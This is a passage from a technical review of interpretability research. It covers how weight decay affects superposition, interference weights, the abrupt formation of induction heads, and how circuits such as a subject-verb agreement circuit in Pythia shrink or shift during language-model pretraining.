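They did find that loss falls with width at nearly the rate the toy model predicts, although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the mechanism behind this agreement has not been established. If superposition is the reason, making features cleaner by this measure could make a model worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers should encourage superposition, because it might allow smaller models to match larger ones.

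### Slower decay and single-meaning neurons

Weight decay had a different effect in an earlier experiment. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network, usually with 1,024 neurons, to recover them. They tested whether the network's neurons would separate the features, which overlapped in the input. They counted a neuron as having a single meaning if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to all 512.

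Networks with the same loss differed greatly by this measure. In the one with the highest learning rate, 503 features each had exactly one single-meaning neuron, and five had two. Networks with lower learning rates contained many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. The single-meaning neurons all had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until its feature is strong enough to be distinguished from interference.

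Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neurons activated, which left no gradient to learn from, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone. The decay moved the biases toward zero until the neurons began to activate and the network could learn. They turned the decay off halfway through training.

Slower decay produced more single-meaning neurons when the features were very rare, and also on a harder task that required absolute differences between feature values. The researchers attribute this to fast decay taking the biases through the useful range before the network has learned to use it. With a tenth of the decay, the network has about ten times as many steps to reach a clean solution.

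Longer training also helped when some features were much rarer than others, as the number of single-meaning neurons kept rising after the loss had leveled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss. But even their cleanest networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to many features. Together, these neurons made a rough linear estimate of every feature, so they were not just leftovers from early training.

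### When features occur together

Both of these experiments used features that occur independently, but words in real text don't. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave the standard toy model passages from Wikipedia, each represented as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contains. They found that overlap can help the model when words tend to appear together. For example, "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the model reconstructed that word more accurately from the whole passage than from the word alone.

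The earlier case of two features and one dimension shows why weight decay encourages this. If the features always appear together, the model can use W = (0.71, 0.71), so that both point the same way. When both are active, the output is correct, (1, 1). The squared norm of these weights is 1, compared with 2 for the opposite directions, (1, −1), which fail on this input. Weight decay therefore favors complete overlap. But if only one feature is active, the output is (0.5, 0.5) regardless of which one it is.

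In general, giving each of n features its own direction and filtering out the interference requires a squared norm of about n, while projecting the features onto m shared directions requires only m. With 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the squared norms are about 10,000 and 800. Sharing works well only if the data is close to low-rank, meaning a few patterns account for most of the variation in which words appear.

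The experiments support this argument only roughly. At 800 dimensions, the words clustered weakly by topic without weight decay and clearly when λ was 4. Clusters also persisted over a wider range of model sizes with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues compared only these two values of λ and judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Overlapping features may still be easy to read. The directions for the twelve months overlapped in one model, but a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98. But words that the model reconstructed poorly also appeared near related words on the maps, so a word's position can reveal its topic even when the model hardly represents the word itself.

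### Why the results differ

The experiments applied weight decay to different parameters and measured different kinds of cleanliness.

| Experiment | What decays | Features | Effect of stronger or faster decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Independent | Fewer features, with less overlap |
| Jermyn and colleagues | Biases, for half of training | Independent | Fewer single-meaning neurons on some tasks |
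| Prieto and colleagues | Weights | Correlated | More sharing between related features |

The decay on biases weakened the networks' protection against interference, so we can infer little from it about the effect of decay on all the weights. It also stopped well before the end of training, so its speed mattered only because it influenced which solution the network found. In Liu's experiments, decay continued throughout training and changed which solution was best.

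The difference between Liu's and Prieto's results probably comes from the data. A model can reduce its weights by merging correlated features, but when features are independent, it can do so mainly by dropping the least important ones. Text contains both rare and correlated features, so weight decay could lead the same language model to drop some features and merge others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that regularization can produce neurons with several meanings even when there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

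Training length also complicates these comparisons. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that a model without superposition learns features in order of importance, while one with superposition learns them in parallel. If training stops early, a model without superposition may therefore look simple because it hasn't yet learned the less important features.

Training on repeated data can also lead the toy model to store individual examples in superposition instead of features. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found this with small datasets in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). Liu's and Jermyn's models always trained on new examples, so their results don't show whether weight decay would remove this kind of memorization.

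### Interference between circuits

Overlapping features also create unintended connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They first represented the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates it using 4,096 features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated the strength of every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits. These connections are called virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately, and each is the product of several of the model's matrices.

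The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters, and they all pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions. For example, the direct connections from each of the 4,096 tokens to each possible next token make up 16.8 million virtual weights, but the embedding and unembedding that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers. The model can't adjust every connection independently, so strengthening a useful one also changes others.

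Turner and colleagues define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. For instance, the model can correctly complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", even though the strongest direct connection from the prompt's last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

They gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a virtual weight w that leads to a logit, it is

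effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. Suppose w = 2 and s = 1. If p is 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.5, but if p is 0.0001, it is only 0.0002. A large virtual weight can therefore have almost no effect when other parts of the model make its target very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing a virtual weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. In an earlier toy model of interference weights (2025), this score predicted whether a virtual weight belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement.

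Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful effects were about 13 times as large as the harmful ones. The great majority of the most effective virtual weights were helpful.

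Most virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% increased it by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. But keeping 30% still leaves about 99 million connections, far too many to read one by one. Removing interference is therefore not enough to produce a small circuit, at least when researchers describe the model in terms of these tokens and features.

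The study varied neither weight decay nor training length. The researchers trained the model without weight decay for a single pass through its data and scored only the final checkpoint. The loss was still falling when training stopped. Weight decay's effect on interference is hard to predict because decay can't act on virtual weights directly. It shrinks the underlying matrices, which carry both useful and harmful connections. Based on the toy models, decay could reduce interference by removing rare features or increase it by making related features share directions. Researchers could test this by training the same small transformer with several levels of weight decay and scoring its virtual weights at checkpoints throughout training.

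## The abrupt appearance of induction heads

Language models also go through abrupt transitions, although usually without grokking's long initial period of memorization. The best-studied transition is the appearance of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Researchers have followed it in toy transformers and in language models with a billion parameters or more, and both provide evidence on whether the circuit is cleaner afterward.

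### How two heads copy a sequence

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again. A good guess for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes what it finds into the residual stream. The stream at B now carries the information "preceded by A" as well as B itself. This head is called a previous-token head.
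2. At the second A, a head in a later layer compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The query matches positions preceded by A, so the head attends to B.
3. The same head copies B to the output, which raises the logit for B.

The later head is the induction head. The method works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in the training text. If A has not appeared before, the head has no match and attends to the first token of the text, where it has almost no effect.

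A one-layer transformer can't do this because its keys come straight from the token embeddings, so B has the same key whatever came before it. The previous-token head solves this problem by changing what the later head can read at B.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

The information "preceded by A" that an earlier head writes is of little use until a later head reads it, and the later head can't attend to the right position without it. Early in training, improving either head alone hardly lowers the loss, so the gradient barely strengthens either. Once both work a little, each makes the other more useful, and they improve together quickly.

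Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which three learned quantities must multiply to the right value. In a simplified version with single numbers, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate

rate of change of a = bc · (1 − abc)

If b and c are close to zero, a hardly changes, however large the error is. The table shows how long learning takes if each unlearned number starts at 0.01 and the others are already at their final value of 1.

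| Numbers still to learn | Time until the product reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about as long in every case, but the wait before it varies, so the rise looks sudden when the wait is long.

To find the parts that matter in a real network, Singh's group trained transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

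The researchers then retrained the network while holding parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start, a method they call clamping. Giving it a perfect previous-token attention pattern barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Giving it everything the first layer has to provide shortened the transition from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they also supplied the matching step and left only the copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning, with no transition. They conclude that the transition comes from the interaction of the previous-token step, matching and copying.

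Increasing the number of characters in the data slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the transition.

Clamping also exposed a weakness of progress measures. A researcher can train a network normally and repair a part afterwards at each checkpoint, rather than clamping that part throughout training. By this measure, copying also appeared abruptly, although the network learned it smoothly when the matching step was already in place. A progress measure built from checkpoints can therefore show when a part formed, but not whether that part caused the abruptness.

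In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem with a simplified transformer. The model reads a list of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. If each item is a vector of length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. They prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D, provided that the weights all start at zero, the data has no preferred direction and each training step uses the average over all possible data.

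Only three of these 19 "pseudo-parameters" were large at the end of training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and one copies that label to the output. These correspond closely to the three parts that Singh's group found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was almost the same, but the drop came slightly earlier. They also prove that the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

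This circuit is very clean, partly because of the model's design. Muşat and colleagues concatenate each layer's output to the existing vector instead of adding it, so information from different layers can't overlap. In an ordinary transformer, the layers share the same dimensions.

### The transition in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues first described the transition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, which here means how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a passage. Their score is the average loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 500th.

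In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The score then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training and was similar for models of very different sizes.

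Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster than before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes. No scheduled change in the learning rate or the weight decay coincided with the window, so neither can explain the timing.

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models were much better after the transition at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They were worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies earlier continuations should produce both changes.

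Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at B can then carry information about A without a previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and in deeper models it appeared earlier than usual. This fits the explanation of abruptness above, since smearing the keys removes one of the parts the model would otherwise have to learn.

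Ablations gave stronger evidence, but only in small models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also warn that a constant in-context learning score doesn't imply a constant mechanism. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so keeping the score constant may require new mechanisms.

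### What sets the timing

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not universal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes (B, the number of passages per training step) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per passage). They fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

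tokens ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 passages per step, it gives about 410 million tokens but fewer than 800 steps. Its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

Models formed stronger induction heads when more of their training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, but the amount of repetition did not affect when the heads formed. No induction heads formed when passages were 16 tokens long or shorter. Models trained with larger batches ended training with weaker heads, but every model in this comparison trained on one billion tokens, so those with larger batches also took fewer steps. The formula has no term for weight decay.

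A sudden transition might also come from a sudden change in the data, such as a run of unusually repetitive documents. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found no sign of this in four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with many public checkpoints. They estimated how much each training example strengthened a particular head, using all the data from a period that included the transition. The most influential examples contained repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and computer code, but they were spread evenly over the training steps, with no cluster before the transition.

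These examples affected the speed of learning. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential examples (at most 10% of the data), the heads emerged later, and when they repeated these examples, the heads emerged earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar scores in both cases. Even when they ignored the gradients from a random 95% of examples, the heads' score still rose noticeably. The data seems to provide steady pressure toward induction, while the abruptness seems to come from how the circuit's parts depend on each other.

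### Training without a reward for copying

If copying drives the transition, removing the benefit of copying should remove the transition too. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in language models with one billion parameters. They left out the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that a model could predict by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the passage. The models still read these tokens but were not trained to predict them.

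After 5,000 steps, a normally trained model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, while the model with no reward for copying reached 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so having less to learn from did not cause the drop.

The heads also developed differently in the two models. Şahin and colleagues gave each head a prefix-matching score, the average share of its attention that goes to the position an induction head should attend to. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80%, all within a short period. In the model trained without the reward for copying, only one head did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in that model attended like induction heads but lowered the probability of the token they attended to instead of copying it.

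Yet the model without the reward for copying could still learn from examples in its context. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Their average accuracy was similar, at 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the other. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, the normal model scored 15.1% and the model without the reward for copying scored 22.1%.

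These results weaken Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Their score mainly measures copying. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, even the normal model showed no sudden improvement. The abrupt transition therefore seems to be limited to one circuit, or a group of similar circuits, and other forms of in-context learning seem to develop more gradually.

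### In-context learning can fade

In the matching task with random labels, a network had to use the context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 handwritten characters, each with 20 drawings and a fixed label. Every input contained eight labeled drawings followed by an unlabeled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabeled one, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

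The researchers tested which method a network was using by randomly replacing the labels in its inputs with 0 or 1. Only a network that used the context could get these inputs right. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, peaked and then declined until the ability had disappeared, even though the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the networks slowly got better at recalling labels from their weights. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

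The ability faded in models of every depth tested, and also when token embeddings from a language model replaced the drawings. It lasted longer when there were more characters to memorize, or when some characters were moderately more common than others.

Singh, Chan and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, since memorization replaces a general method. They therefore tried L2 regularization, the form of weight decay that adds a penalty to the loss. Stronger regularization reduced the fading, up to a point, and in some runs seemed to prevent it. Recall from the weights appeared to fade instead. The efficiency argument would lead us to expect this if copying from the context takes less weight than storing the labels of 1,600 characters. The argument doesn't explain why networks without regularization ended up memorizing.

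Regularization can also have the reverse effect. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyzes a minimal model of the same competition. Without regularization, the attention mechanism keeps getting stronger, though more and more slowly, and in-context learning never fades. With an L2 penalty on the attention weights alone, in-context learning fades once the rest of the network has memorized the data well enough. Little error then remains to produce a gradient, so the penalty shrinks the attention weights.

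The two results are compatible, because a penalty on the attention weights puts only one method at a disadvantage. But the minimal model can't account for the fading that Singh, Chan and colleagues saw in transformers with no regularization, so something else must contribute to it. Neither study shows whether this fading also happens in language models. Much of what a language model has to copy, such as the name of a new character in a story, is not in its weights, so memorization couldn't easily replace copying.

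### Is there a cleanup phase?

In modular addition, cleanup follows circuit formation. If induction heads have a similar cleanup phase, the circuit should become smaller after the jump, or other mechanisms should lose their influence on the same predictions.

The small transformers with random labels show little sign that the circuit becomes smaller. All eight heads in the second layer ended up behaving at least partly like induction heads. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together reached about the same. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that they played no part.

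The extra heads seem to help mainly during training. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each network still learned to solve the task but took longer. The full network kept its extra heads after they were no longer needed.

These networks were trained with plain Adam and, as far as the published settings show, no weight decay, so nothing pushed them to keep their weights small. It isn't clear that weight decay would have removed the duplicates. In the simple model of efficiency described earlier, equally efficient circuits with κ = 2 have the same total penalty however they divide the output between them. But each induction head needs its own weights for matching, which should favor fewer heads.

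One change in the same networks does look like cleanup. Early in training, the first-layer heads also influenced the output directly, perhaps through simple statistics about which tokens occur together. By the end, removing this direct influence lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. This cruder mechanism had faded, apparently without weight decay.

In larger models, the circuit changes but doesn't clearly shrink. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined public checkpoints of the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu also looked for attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains.

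| Model | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

Induction heads formed and attention sinks spread at token counts that differed by a factor of more than 10 in OLMo and about 20 in OLMoE, so these are separate transitions. The gap in OLMoE may be larger, because the model already had induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint. In Pythia, sinks started to appear by the same checkpoint as induction heads but took much longer to become common. Sinks spread gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, the share of heads with sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints, but these were 147 billion tokens apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

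After induction heads first formed, their number stayed between about three and six, but which heads did induction changed. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final group were in both. In OLMo, this was because new heads joined. In the other two models, new heads joined and some of the strongest early heads stopped doing induction. Tigges and colleagues found similar replacements in other Pythia circuits.

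Xu used ablation to find out what happened to the heads that dropped out. In Pythia, removing three of them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same three at the end of training had no measurable effect, because they had turned into attention sinks. The same happened to one OLMoE head. Another OLMoE head switched to attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. It no longer counted as an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the model's final accuracy of 4–5% on this test. Defining a circuit only by its attention pattern can therefore leave out important components.

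Like the memorizing components in modular addition, the heads that turned into sinks lost their influence after the general mechanism had formed. But these heads had been part of that mechanism, and other heads took over their function. By a looser standard, which counts every Pythia head with more induction-like attention than chance would produce, the circuit grew from 20 heads at step 1,000 to between 33 and 43 later in training.

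By the end of training, sinks made up 58% of the heads in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE. If most of these heads do nothing, the models are simpler than they look. But Xu tested the heads on random tokens, and a head that specializes in something else, such as computer code, may attend to the first token because such text contains nothing for it to match. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so particular heads could develop differently in another run.

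### Comparison with grokking

The transitions look alike on a plot, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Grokking on modular addition | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A small table, repeated thousands of times | Mostly new text in language models |
| Before the jump | Low training loss, high test loss | High training and test loss |
| What improves at the jump | Performance on new examples only | Performance on training and new examples |
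| Likely reason for the delay | The general circuit develops more slowly than memorization | Each part is of little use without the others |
| Weight decay | Necessary in most experiments, and stronger decay usually shortens the delay | Not necessary in small networks, with no known effect on timing |
| Rank | Falls after the network generalizes | Rises in the heads as they form |
| Afterwards | Memorizing components shrink | Some heads change function, and others replace them |

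The difference in rank comes from Xu's measurements of how many independent directions each head's output used. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 well before the head began to do induction, and peaked at 48 when it did. A head that can copy any token needs many directions, so high rank doesn't indicate a messy circuit here. The number later fell to 28, which might reflect some compression, but it would also fall if the head had come to copy fewer kinds of tokens.

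In both kinds of transition, final accuracy is a poor indicator of how redundant the circuit is, and the parts of the mechanism can develop before performance improves. In the induction circuit, however, these parts remain weak until they begin to reinforce each other.

Whether weight decay makes an induction circuit cleaner is still unknown. None of these studies trained language models with different amounts of decay and compared the size of their induction circuits. None deleted the whole circuit at successive checkpoints to see how much copying the rest of the model could still do, as Nanda and colleagues did with excluded loss. Such a test would have to delete the heads that detect earlier occurrences of a token, which Xu's attention threshold misses. The 2023 experiments on fading varied L2 regularization over very long runs, but they recorded which method the networks relied on, not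 how many heads it used.

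## How circuits change across language-model pretraining

To test whether a circuit becomes smaller or better separated from the rest of the model, researchers can extract the circuit for one task at many checkpoints of the same language model. Counting induction heads doesn't show either change. In the clearest case, a circuit for grammar shrank to about a twentieth of its early size while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Other circuits fluctuated or grew, and the results differ partly because of how researchers measure circuits.

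### Stable methods, changing parts

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints that covered 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: the one about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Each circuit had to keep at least 80% of the full model's performance.

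Most models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size. The heads they needed appeared at about the same time. For example, the heads that copy the correct name in the John-and-Mary task formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training.

Individual heads then changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. To find out whether the model's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues analyzed the circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect which name has appeared twice, and a second group uses this to steer the name-copying heads toward the other name. The name-copying heads then copy that name to the output, while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

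The researchers then measured how much each step depended on the expected heads at earlier checkpoints. The heads that act on the output accounted for over 70% of the relevant effect, and none of the steps changed dramatically once the circuit had formed. The method therefore persisted even as the heads that carried it out changed.

Circuit size, counted in heads and MLPs, was much less stable. It stayed constant in some cases and fluctuated considerably in others, with no clear pattern by model or task. Larger models had larger circuits on average, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. But larger models also have more heads and MLPs to include, so their circuits don't necessarily take up a larger share of the model.

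Counting whole components can also hide changes inside them. Each MLP in Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons, but it counts as one component whether the task depends on 500 of them or five.

### A grammar circuit that shrinks

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, counted neurons instead. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. After "The guard near the doctors", for instance, a model should prefer "is" to "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. It got a pair right only if it also preferred "are" after "The guards near the doctors".

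The models learned this quickly. At step 512, they still almost always gave singular verbs the higher probability and got fewer than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b got 99.0% right and the typical Pythia-410m run got 96.9%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%.

Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun by their estimated contribution to the correct verb. They defined k₅₀ as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are together at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient for agreement. They tested necessity by replacing the neurons' activity with its average.

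To test sufficiency, they copied the neurons' activity from the "guards" sentence into the "guard" sentence and measured how far the prediction moved toward "are". The neurons are 100% sufficient if this has the same effect as changing the noun itself. The sufficiency test described earlier instead keeps only the circuit intact.

| Training step | k₅₀ in Pythia-1b | Median k₅₀ in Pythia-410m | Range across the ten runs |
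|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 345–766 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 68–357 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 29–349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14–178 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 9–58 |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | 22 | 6–255 |

In most runs, the largest part of the shrinkage had happened by step 18,000, about an eighth of the way through training, although Yao and colleagues describe it as leveling off around halfway through. After step 50,000, the circuit continued to shrink in six of the Pythia-410m runs and grew in the other four. In every run, the circuit still ended with fewer neurons than it had at step 2,000.

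Pythia-1b's circuit shrank mainly by losing neurons rather than replacing them. All 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still there at the end.

A falling k₅₀ shows that the effect has become concentrated in fewer neurons, which can happen because a few neurons become stronger or because the others become weaker. k₅₀ measures size at a fixed threshold, not residue, so the other 500 or so neurons may still be contributing. With a threshold of 30% or 70% instead of 50%, the counts still generally fell, but at 70% the count for Pythia-1b rose again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues think this is because the final circuit also depends on neurons close to the output, which k₅₀ leaves out.

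The researchers compare the shrinkage to grokking, but it is closer to the late compression in some modular addition networks, which continued long after the networks had generalized. The models already got nearly all the test pairs right at step 2,000, and the researchers had generated these sentences from templates, so the early neurons were probably not storing answers to whole sentences. The neurons might have stored whether individual nouns were singular or plural, since the test used only 16 different subjects.

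### The signal takes a different route

The model also needs attention heads to carry the subject's number from the noun to the position where it predicts the verb. The table shows how much agreement in Pythia-1b depended on each of three heads, measured as the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency. "L15 H7" means head 7 in layer 15, the model's last layer.

| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
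|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 (end) | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Head L13 H7 gradually replaced L15 H7 while accuracy stayed high. The neurons' connections to these heads changed as well. Yao and colleagues blocked one head at a time and measured how much of each neuron's effect disappeared. Early in training, most of the important neurons in layers before the heads acted through L15 H7. Later, they acted through both heads, and by the end mainly through L13 H7.

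The leading head did not consistently shift to an earlier layer in the ten Pythia-410m runs. It stayed the same in four runs, and was replaced by a head in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The three most important heads changed in every run. A shift to an earlier layer might be an advantage, because a head in layer 13 leaves two more layers of neurons that can process its output.

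The Pythia-410m runs also don't show the same concentration on one head. The leading head's score was lower at the end of training than at step 2,000 in eight of the ten runs, and the median fell from 69% to 54%. Whether the circuit became cleaner depends on which part researchers measure, because these models came to need fewer neurons at the noun but most of them relied less on a single head.

### After a loss spike

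Two of the Pythia-410m runs had loss spikes, sudden increases in training loss. Their circuits grew again at the same points.

In one run, this happened around step 83,000. Agreement accuracy did not drop, but the number of neurons in the circuit rose sharply and then fell to 30 by the end of training. None of the 12 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000 was among those 30.

The other run had its spike around step 123,000, and the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree. It relearned the task, but its final circuit had 255 neurons, only one of which was among the 35 in the circuit at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that training ended before the new circuit could shrink.

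In these runs, the time since a circuit formed seems to affect its size. The circuit that formed at step 83,000 was large at first and then shrank, as the original one had done. If the total amount of training or weight decay determined the circuit's size, it should have been small from the start. But this evidence comes from only two runs, and a loss spike can disturb many other parts of a model.

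### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit they could find in the final version of Pythia-1b. It has three parts:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 process the number of the subject noun. They are highly active when the noun is plural.
2. L13 H7 carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the possible verbs. Some favor the correct form and others oppose it.

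In the full model, the log-probability of the correct verb is 3.48 higher than that of the wrong one. Ablating the circuit reduces this difference to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Changing the noun moves the difference from 3.48 to −3.48, and copying only the circuit's activity moves it to −2.29. The circuit's sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

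These 18 neurons do nearly as well as all 114,688 neurons in the same layers, which are 83% necessary and 88% sufficient when combined with the head. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

The circuit also works on sentences that the researchers did not use to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It worked on sentences with relative clauses, such as "The guard that liked the doctor", but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

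This is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. It leaves out L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition, which also carry information about number. It also leaves out the first MLP, because ablating it damages too much else. The researchers selected some of the neurons by hand and removed three that made little difference, so the procedure would be hard to repeat on other tasks.

They tested whether a few neurons could have done as much at an early checkpoint, though they did not build a matching circuit for it. They measured how much necessity the 16 top-ranked neurons added to that of the heads alone, and compared this with what a pool of 1,024 neurons added. The 16 neurons added 12% as much as the full pool at step 2,000 and 52% as much at the end of training.

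### Circuits that grow

A model can learn the simple rule for agreement early, but it has to learn facts separately. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked how OLMo-7B recalled 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. They traced each prediction back through the model and kept every component whose contribution passed a fixed threshold.

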